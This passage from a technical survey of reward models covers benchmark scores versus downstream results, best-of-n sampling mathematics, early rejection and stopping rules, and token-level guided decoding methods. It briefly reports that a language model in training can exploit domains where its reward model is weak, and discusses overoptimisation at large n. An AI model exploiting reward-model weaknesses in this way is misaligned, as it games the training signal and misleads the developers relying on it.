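| Focus | 495 | Answers a slightly different question | 94.2 | 98.4 |
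| Ties | 102 | Not one of several valid answers | 81.1 | 90.6 |

The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A chatbot trained with a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would learn to say "red" every time.

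Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, falls from 93.1 to 73.1. Part of the drop comes from the format, because the model now has to score the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If it had an independent 93.1% chance of getting each comparison right, it would get all three right 81% of the time, so the harder questions would account for roughly the other eight points.

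Precise instructions is by far the weakest domain, but it has only 160 prompts, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so each of these prompts counts three times as much as one from Focus. The labels also have limitations. Factuality questions were kept only if two AI models agreed on which answer was accurate, which removed about 30% of them, probably including many of the hard ones. In one safety prompt, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer labeled correct is a refusal, which not every developer would want.

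### Does a good score predict a good result?

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling, where the reward model picks one of 16 answers. The average score of the chosen answers on seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction-following correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. A fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote the answers. Stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference, so the correlation may be lower for developers with strong models.

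They then trained the same language model against 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The two columns on the right use different sets of tests, so their scores can't be compared.

| Reward model built on | Training comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
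|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu + Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu + Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, deliberately spoiled | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking among 16 answers (best-of-16) but almost useless for PPO. With PPO, one that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the language model's score by six points. Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation between benchmark score and performance of 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.72 for PPO, but three deliberately bad reward models strongly affect these results. Without them, the correlation is 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. The benchmark can therefore help a developer avoid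 a terrible reward model, but it can't rank the decent ones for reinforcement learning.

The negative figure comes mostly from mismatches between the reward model and the language model. Training with any of the nine reward models that shared the language model's lineage and training prompts gave final scores between 59.5 and 60.7. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave scores between 54.5 and 56.4, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help. Llama Instruct and Tulu descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so "same lineage" is a stricter condition than "same family". Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. The evidence for a mismatch effect comes from three reward models and one language model,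 which is enough to justify a trial run before trusting an outside reward model, but not enough to rule out using one.

In 2024, Frick and colleagues used human votes to test nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Each reward model scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers built a set of comparisons between its highest-scoring and lower-ranked answers, then fine-tuned Llama on that set with DPO. They put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 blind votes. The best one would be expected to win about 55% of votes against the original Llama model. Four ranked slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

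Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results. Accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes was a much better predictor, and accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories was the best, with a correlation of about 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model in training can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. Their sample was small, and all nine reward models came from the top of one ranking, which makes a correlation with that ranking unreliable. The votes used to predict the results also came from the same website as those used to measure them.

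Two benchmarks from 2026 leave open whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in use. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between its scores and best-of-n results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The p-values suggest that the comparison used about nine reward models, too few to distinguish the two correlations, and the best-of-n results were scored by similarity to a real counsellor's reply. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, has a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both correlations are weak, though higher than those of the two benchmarks it compares itself with.

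### Why accuracy can mislead

Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. In the Schrödinger's cat example, 4.48 against 4.47 counts as a full success, but under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 0.01 means the higher-scoring output has only a 50.25% chance of being preferred. Best-of-n can use even a gap this small because it picks the output with the top score. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps, so when scores are nearly equal, the language model has almost nothing to learn from.

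*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model, however accurate, trains a language model slowly if its scores vary little over the outputs that the language model tends to produce. The reward variance is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. The time that training needs to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold.

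In one experiment, researchers used a large reward model as the true reward. They compressed its scores without changing their order to create a reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training with less accurate reward models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of the language model's own outputs correctly, raised the true reward considerably faster. For the first few passes through the data, some of these models raised it more than training on the true reward itself did. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the early gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94.

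A reward model needs to be accurate as well as have a wide spread of scores. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, the one with the widest spread produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise with that score. Which of the four worked best also depended on the language model, because the same reward model can separate one model's typical outputs well and another's hardly at all. This may partly explain the lineage effect.

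Accuracy is also insensitive to rare, large errors. Suppose one output in 100 has a quirk that earns it an undeserved top score. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an output, so accuracy falls by at most 2 points. But when the reward model picks from 16 outputs, it picks a faulty one 15% of the time, and when it picks from 100, it does so 63% of the time. Frick and colleagues saw this effect on a programming test, where many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates rose towards 32.

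### Checks before use

A developer choosing a reward model can start with benchmarks, using them to discard bad models and check scores in the domains that matter for the product. The weakest of these domains deserves more attention than the average. The developer can then sample outputs from the language model that the reward model will steer. Scoring 16 outputs for each of a few hundred real prompts quickly shows whether the scores are spread out or bunched together. Finally, people can label a few hundred pairs of these outputs to check the reward model's accuracy. With 400 pairs, the estimate is accurate to within about 5 points, which is enough to detect a reward model that did well on a benchmark but does badly on these outputs.

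The highest-scoring outputs in the sample are worth reading one by one because rare errors are concentrated there. Another useful test is to rewrite some wrong answers to be longer and better formatted, as in RM-Bench, and count how often they score higher than the right ones.

For best-of-n, testing the reward model on prompts with checkable answers comes close to real use. For reinforcement learning, the reward model should preferably start from the same model it will train, and a short training run is the only direct test. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, uses a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Its developers first ran it on the preferred and rejected answers in each candidate dataset. During training, they scored outputs for a separate set of prompts every five steps, and they tracked and penalised answer length. Scoring answers to new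 prompts with the same reward model shows whether the gains in score carry over, but showing that the answers are getting better takes human judgements or automatic tests not used in training.

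## Picking the best of several finished outputs

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. It has three steps for each prompt:

1. Draw n outputs independently from the base model.
2. Score each finished output with the reward model.
3. Return the output with the highest score and discard the rest.

Only the order of the scores matters, whereas the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective also depends on the gaps between them.

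Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n returns a particular output $y$, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. All n draws must score no higher than $y$, and at least one of them must be $y$. If $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower, then

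$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

In the earlier example, the base model produces A, B and C (in rising order of score) 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%, B with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ ≈ 53%, and C with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

### How far selection moves the model

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model is

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

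The formula can be derived from each output's percentile $u$, the share of the base model's outputs that score below it, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that best-of-n multiplies the base model's probability of an output by $n u^{n-1}$ if outputs form a continuum and never tie. With n = 4, an output at the top becomes four times as likely, and one at the median becomes half as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the returned outputs, which is $\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$. The average of $\ln u$ for the best of n draws is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$.

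| n | KL from base (nats) | Chance of outscoring a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Because text is discrete, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. Researchers had long treated it as exact for text until Beirami and colleagues proved otherwise. In the A, B, C example, the true divergence is 0.52 nats at n = 4, where the formula gives 0.64, and 2.29 nats at n = 64, where the formula gives 3.17. The true divergence can never exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the divergence of always returning C, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

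The difference is negligible for long answers. If no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is 0.008 nats when $\delta$ is one in a million and n = 64. The difference matters for prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was clearly too high once n reached 20. Papers that used the formula to plot reward against KL divergence therefore made best-of-n look somewhat worse than it is.

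The last column of the table gives the probability that the best-of-n winner outscores a fresh sample from the base model. Comparing the two involves n + 1 outputs from that model: n for best-of-n and one as the fresh sample. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability is $n/(n+1)$. If a tie counts as half a win, ties can only lower this probability.

### What people thought of the winners in WebGPT

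The 98.5% figure at n = 64 follows from sorting alone, so it would hold even if the reward model gave every output a random score. It doesn't measure whether people like the selected output. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reported an early large test of that.

The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters, to answer questions with the help of a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer that cited those quotations. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters could use the references instead of doing their own research, and only had to judge whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim. Even so, a comparison took about ten minutes.

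The team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. It then collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the final reward models on around 16,000 of them, and kept the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling its parameter count raised it by about 0.4 points.

People preferred the best-of-64 answer to an unselected answer from the same 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. They preferred it 56% of the time to answers written by the demonstrators the model had learned from.

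Noisy human judgement explains part of the drop from 98.5% to 68%. The raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, so by the earlier formula for independent errors, a single rater picks the better answer about 84% of the time. If the selected answer had been better in 98.5% of cases, such raters would have chosen it about 83% of the time. The other 15 points were probably lost because the reward model sometimes gave its top score to an answer that wasn't the better one, and because many winners were better by so little that raters were close to guessing. A 68% preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.75 points on the Bradley-Terry scale.

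Nakano and colleagues could have predicted this result without collecting new human judgements. They trained a second reward model on separate comparisons, and its scores predicted the human preference for best-of-n answers well. A developer who wants to measure how much selection improves the answers should therefore use a second reward model or new human judgements, not the score used to select them.

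### Selection against reinforcement learning

The team also trained the model by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. People preferred the result to the original model only 58% of the time, 10 points less than for best-of-64. Using both methods together was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the gap:

- Best-of-64 uses far more computing per question, and many attempts at an answer may simply help.
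- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model can judge what it found afterwards.
- Most of the training comparisons came from the imitation-trained model and from best-of-n, so the reward model may have been more reliable on such answers than on those that reinforcement learning produced.
- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, and best-of-n has almost none.

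The distances fit the third reason. The team stopped reinforcement learning at about 12 nats from the starting model, while best-of-64 can't move it by more than 3.17. Reinforcement learning went nearly four times as far for a smaller improvement, and reached kinds of outputs the reward model had been trained on less. But the experiment didn't separate the four reasons, and the first alone makes the comparison uneven, because after training the reinforcement-learning model needed one attempt per question and best-of-64 needed 64. The 58% also comes from one reward model and one training setup from 2021, so it is weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning works now.

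### Choosing n

Compute rises in proportion to n, since every candidate has to be written and scored. The KL divergence rises only with the logarithm of n, so each doubling adds about 0.69 nats once n is large. The score also rises more slowly as n grows. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 64 is 2.34 above. Going from 4 to 16 takes 12 extra outputs and adds 0.74 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 takes 48 and adds only 0.57. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) still treats this trade-off between reward and compute as the method's basic problem.

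Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) write in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that practical values of n run from 4 to 128, but that matching the best fine-tuning methods may take 1,000 to 60,000. A larger n need not make the user wait longer, as long as the candidates fit in the memory of the server's graphics processor (GPU), which can generate them in parallel. In the paper's tests with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 120 candidates at once.

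The right n also depends on model size. In WebGPT, the compute-efficient combinations included best-of-4 with the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 with the 13-billion one and best-of-64 with the 175-billion one. As the computing budget grew, it made sense to increase both the model size and the number of samples.

A developer can choose a sensible n without running a separate experiment for each value by generating 64 outputs for each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them once. The top-scoring output in a random subset of 4, 8, 16 or 32 is what that smaller n would have returned. As in WebGPT, people or a second reward model should judge these winners, since a large n can lead to overoptimisation. If the product will answer millions of prompts, it may be cheaper to fine-tune the model on the winners and generate one output per prompt.

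### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-n spends most of its computing on outputs that it throws away. Speculative rejection, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, stops writing many of them before they are finished:

1. Start far more candidates than the GPU could hold at full length.
2. When its memory is nearly full, score the unfinished texts with the reward model.
3. Stop a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores, and continue the others.
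4. Repeat whenever memory runs short, and return the highest-scoring finished output.

Stopping low-scoring answers early works to the extent that an early score predicts the final one. For a question about hacking into a bank account, an answer that begins by warning that hacking is illegal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end. One that begins by describing how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. In one example, Sun and colleagues scored 1,000 answers after 256 tokens each. Stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and returned the same winner. Achieving that saving would require knowing the eventual winner's early score in advance, which is only possible in hindsight.

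On prompts from AlpacaFarm, a standard set of test instructions, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that ordinary best-of-n would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match, with n between 1,920 and 3,840. That result is for one pairing of language model and reward model, and results for other pairings varied. Some of the advantage may come from better engineering, since Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for their own method but used a standard software library for the baseline.

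They also had GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an AI judge, compare the winners with those of best-of-120.

| Base model | Best-of-3,840 against best-of-120 | Speculative rejection against best-of-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

By the same counting argument as before, the reward model should score the best of 3,840 answers above the best of 120 in 97% of cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only model in the table that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, the AI judge preferred the best of 3,840 in only 53% of cases, so 32 times the computing brought almost no improvement. Speculative rejection also helped this model least, and Sun and colleagues explain that its answers are shorter, which leaves fewer rounds of rejection.

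The method is mainly useful for very large n. Sixteen candidates of ordinary length don't fill a GPU that can hold 120, so no round of rejection would start. The method also uses a reward model to judge partial answers when that model was trained on complete ones, so an answer that begins with a careful detour may be stopped before it gets to the point.

### Stopping when an answer is good enough

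Another way to reduce computation is to vary n from prompt to prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) points out that some prompts yield a strong candidate after a few samples while others need many, so using the same n for all of them can waste computation.

The simplest version draws outputs one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. Beirami and colleagues calculate that if a share $w$ of the base model's outputs reaches the threshold, this rule needs $1/w$ draws on average. The distribution of returned outputs has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/w)$ nats from the base model, and a returned output beats a fresh sample from that model with probability $1-w/2$. Matching the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16 requires $w = 2/17$. The rule then averages 8.5 draws, which is close to half the computing, but the KL divergence is 2.14 nats instead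 of 1.84.

This rule would still need more than 16 draws for about one prompt in seven, and drawing outputs one after another keeps the user waiting. It also requires knowing which score marks the top 2/17 for each prompt, but reward model scores aren't comparable between prompts.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reduces the waiting by generating answers in small batches. After each batch, it checks whether the best answer so far scores above a threshold, and stops if it does. Its faster setting always uses a threshold of zero, so it needs a reward model specially trained to score acceptable answers above zero.

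*BEACON* (2025) instead uses a Bayesian stopping rule that stops sooner when the penalty set for each sample is higher. In its experiments, it matched the accuracy and reward of best-of-n with fewer samples, and did better on both with the same average number. The halving calculated above is a reasonable guide to the savings when the score distribution is known. The savings shrink if the distribution has to be learned from the samples, and grow if some prompts don't benefit from extra samples.

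### Gentler selection rules

Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring output, even if the runner-up scores almost as high, and n can only change in whole steps. Going from one output to two already raises the win rate from 50% to 67%. Two newer rules allow finer control.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n outputs as before but picks among them at random, favouring high scores. It returns output $i$ with probability

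$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

Suppose four outputs score 2, 1, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the rule returns the top one 53% of the time, each of the middle two 20% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. With β = 0.25, it returns the top one 96% of the time. As β approaches zero the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns one of the n at random, which is the same as sampling from the base model. (The original paper writes λ for β. Khalaf and colleagues use λ for 1/β, so a high λ means gentle selection in one paper and harsh selection in the other.)

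This β is the same as the price of moving in the KL-penalised objective. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the exact solution $\pi^*$, and the remaining KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the A, B, C example with β = 1, it is at most 0.18 nats with 4 samples and 0.05 with 16. A small β needs far more samples, because the exact solution then concentrates on outputs that rarely turn up. For scores between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

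$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta})\le\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{n,\beta}$ is the distribution that soft best-of-n produces. With 16 samples this gives 0.09 nats at β = 0.5 but 344 nats at β = 0.1, which guarantees nothing.

Soft selection requires generating n outputs and sometimes gives the user one of the worse ones. That tradeoff is reasonable when the developer doubts the very highest scores or wants varied answers.

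Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, keeps the rule of returning the top score but makes the number of outputs random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one output, and runs best-of-n with the total. The average cost is μ + 1 outputs, and μ doesn't have to be a whole number. In terms of the percentile $u$, the rule multiplies the base model's probability by

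$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

With μ = 3, Best-of-Poisson draws four outputs on average and makes an output at the very top of the score distribution four times as likely, exactly as best-of-4 does. But best-of-4 cuts the probability of an output at the 10th percentile to 0.4% of its original value, while Best-of-Poisson cuts it only to 9%, because about one time in 20 it draws a single output and returns it regardless of score.

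Khalaf and colleagues found that the rule moves the model at most 0.007 nats further than the exact solution does at the same average reward. This limit holds when the reward is the percentile itself. The exact solution for raw scores can be quite different, for instance when one rare answer scores far above all the others.

Ordinary best-of-n is close to optimal by the same standard. Best-of-4 outscores a fresh sample 80% of the time at a distance of 0.64 nats, and no method could reach 80% with less than 0.62. Best-of-Poisson needs about 4.7 outputs on average to reach 80%, so it uses 17% more computing to save at most 0.02 nats. Its main advantage is that developers can adjust the average number of outputs continuously, which helps when the best setting is between two and three.

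## Steering an output while it is being generated

Best-of-n can only choose among complete answers from the base model. If only one answer in a thousand starts well, nearly all the computation goes into answers that went wrong in the first sentence. Guided decoding uses the reward to change the probabilities of the next token while the answer is still incomplete. It leaves the base model's parameters unchanged, so a developer can strengthen, weaken or turn off the steering for each request.

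### The ideal rule

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective assigns a probability to each complete answer. Following it one token at a time requires knowing what each unfinished text is worth. For an unfinished text $s$, define its value as

$$V(s)=\beta\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the complete answers $y$ that the base model might write from $s$. Write $st$ for the text with one more token $t$ added. The ideal rule for the next token is

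$$\pi^*(t\mid s)=\pi_0(t\mid s)\,\frac{e^{V(st)/\beta}}{e^{V(s)/\beta}}$$

The formula divides the value after each token by β, exponentiates the result, multiplies it by the token's base probability, and rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Applying it at every step gives exactly the right distribution over complete answers. The denominator at each step equals the exponential in the previous step's numerator, so when the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer are multiplied together, these factors cancel except for the last exponential, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and the first denominator, $Z$.

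Here is one step with β = 1 and three possible tokens:

| Next token | Base probability | Value after it | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Adding the same amount to every candidate's value doesn't affect the choice among them, so errors in the values do harm only if they differ between candidates.

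The value defined above differs slightly from the expected reward. Suppose one token leads to a certain reward of 1, and another to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chances. The expected reward is 1 for both, but with β = 1 the value is 1 for the first and 1.43 for the second, because the exact solution gives extra weight to very good answers. Many practical methods use the expected reward anyway, since it is easier to estimate. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, note that this simpler rule gives the best trade-off between expected value and KL divergence at a single step.

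### Why fragments are hard to score

Scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model can be an unreliable shortcut for estimating its value. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that these scores can be arbitrary, because the usual training loss includes only the scores of complete answers. Two reward models can therefore agree on every complete answer, and so have the same loss, while disagreeing completely about fragments.

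The paper's example is a reward model that gives zero to every unfinished text and the correct score to every finished one. It works perfectly well for best-of-n. In guided decoding, it would multiply every candidate token's probability by the same number until the last token, so nearly the whole answer would come from the unsteered base model.

Real reward models are probably not that bad at scoring unfinished answers, since neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar inputs and the start of a good answer often looks like a short good answer. But a fragment can stop in the middle of a word, or just before the condition that makes a claim true. For example, an answer that starts with "This medicine is safe" may go on to say when the medicine is safe, or it may dangerously leave that out.

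### Scoring fragments anyway

ARGS, a method that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024, accepts this risk. For every token, it goes through four steps:

1. Take the base model's most likely next tokens, for example the top ten.
2. Append each one to the text so far and score the result with an ordinary reward model.
3. Multiply each score by a fixed weight and add it to the logarithm of the token's base probability.
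4. Keep the token with the highest total, or pick one at random with higher totals more likely.

With the numbers in the table and a weight of 1, the totals are −0.69 for A, −0.20 for B and 0.39 for C. If ARGS keeps the highest total, it always picks C, while the ideal rule picks C 53% of the time. ARGS also needs ten reward model scores per token, or about 600 for a 60-token summary.

### Learning what a fragment is worth

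Mudgal and colleagues proposed controlled decoding, which trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward from a fragment of text. The base model completes many fragments, an ordinary reward model scores the completed texts, and the network learns to predict those scores from the fragments. The reward model therefore scores only complete texts. However, the estimates depend on how that base model completes fragments, so a new base model requires new training.

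Rashid and colleagues proposed a different method, PARGS, in 2024. They cut both answers in a comparison to the same length and trained the reward model to prefer the start of the better answer. No person judged those fragments, and the start of the better answer may be no better than the start of the other. With enough data, though, the gap between two fragments' scores predicts which one is more likely to lead to the preferred answer.

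They compared these methods on three tasks. The table gives the average reward over 100 prompts per task, as measured by a reward model that scores full answers, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 large | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | General instructions, Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
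| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries. In dialogue, the three guided methods differ by no more than the statistical error, about 0.2 for each. ARGS raised the reward on all three tasks, so its fragment scores must contain some useful information despite the proof.

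Best-of-10 did much better than guided decoding with the two larger base models. It seems to have picked its winners with the same reward model that measured the results, which would inflate its score, but GPT-4, used as a judge, also rated it higher. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to best-of-10 only 36% of the time, with 11% ties. But PARGS needed less computing. With Llama 2, which was about 20 times larger than its reward model, PARGS took 47% more computing than an unsteered answer, while best-of-10 took 900% more. With GPT-2 large, whose reward model was relatively big, PARGS took 430% more.

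### Reward models built for the next token

PARGS still has to score each candidate token separately. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaRMA, a reward model built like a language model, which processes the text so far once and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training alternates between the usual goal of scoring preferred complete answers above rejected ones and making each fragment's score equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Applied from the end of an answer back to its beginning, the second goal gives each fragment the score of the highest-scoring complete answer that begins with it.

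The paper argues that a fragment should be judged by the best answer it can lead to, and that controlled decoding is wrong to use the average reward. In its example, one fragment leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers the second fragment, although the best answer starts with the first.

The average is correct only when β is very large and the steering is gentle, and the maximum only when β is close to zero. By the definition of value above, the first fragment is worth 5.31 when β = 1, which is more than 4, but only 2.97 when β = 5. Using the maximum also assumes that the steered model will find the best continuation, which is optimistic if the base model almost never writes it.

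The 2025 experiments used Llama 3.2 1B as the base model for summaries and Pythia 2.8B for dialogue, and measured reward and total generation time.

| Method | Summaries: reward | Summaries: minutes | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
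| CARDS (segment by segment) | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA was about six times as fast as ARGS on summaries and got a higher reward. It roughly matched the fine-tuned models, which ran as fast as the base model because they need no reward model during generation. The tests used 100 prompts for summaries and 50 for dialogue, with errors of up to 0.2, so the ranking of the top four methods in dialogue is unreliable.

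*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) also uses a reward model built like a language model, but derives the reward from its token probabilities. An answer's total reward is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, and training pushes the preferred answer's total above the rejected one's. To pick a token, GenARM raises the reward model's probability for each candidate to the power 1/β and multiplies the result by the base model's probability. If the reward model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the base model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as before, the products at β = 1 are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.14. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives new probabilities of 20%, 24% and 56%.

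Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward for complete answers, apart from a constant for each prompt that makes no difference. The proof doesn't cover how GenARM picks tokens. GenARM rescales the probabilities at every step, which generally gives a different distribution from rescaling once over all complete answers, so it only approximates the exact solution.

GenARM works well in practice, at least according to an AI judge. On 300 dialogue prompts with a 7-billion-parameter base model, GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS 65% of the time and preferred ARGS 26% of the time. Against DPO, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. The reward model can be smaller than the base model, so Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer a 70-billion-parameter base model. This closed more than 70% of the gap between the large model and a version of it fine-tuned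 with DPO.

A developer can combine several such reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The base model's probabilities are multiplied by those of each reward model, raised to a separate exponent, so the developer can change the balance by adjusting the exponents, without retraining.

Speed measurements differ widely between papers. Xu and colleagues needed 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS and 87 with CARDS. ARGS was therefore about 11 times as fast as CARDS in their tests, but it was slower than CARDS in the 2025 tests by Rashid and colleagues. The two groups used different models and settings, and programs can score ten candidates either in parallel or one after another. Anyone choosing a method for speed should time it on their own hardware.

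When Xu and colleagues used ARGS to steer models in the Tulu 2 family, it often produced gibberish as the answers got longer. If a wrong fragment score leads ARGS to choose an unlikely token, that token becomes part of the text that the language model and the reward model process at the next step. The text is then slightly stranger than anything in their training data, which makes the next score less reliable.

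### Choosing whole segments

Partial outputs can be easier to score at a natural break. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) applies this to models that describe images. For each sentence, the model writes up to 30 candidates, reward models score the caption so far with each candidate added, and the highest-scoring one is kept. The reward models score only at the end of sentences because an incomplete word can lower the score of an otherwise accurate caption.

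The method combines two rewards. One comes from a model trained to prefer captions without invented objects, and the other estimates how many of the objects in the image the caption mentions. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance. The results for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a standard set of photographs were as follows:

| Selection rule | Mentioned objects that aren't there | Real objects mentioned |
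|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy reward only | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| 25% accuracy, 75% coverage | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| Coverage reward only | 24.2% | 85.2% |

With a 25% weight on accuracy, the share of invented objects fell by half and coverage stayed the same. With coverage alone, the captions mentioned more real objects but also many more invented ones, because that reward doesn't penalize inventing objects.

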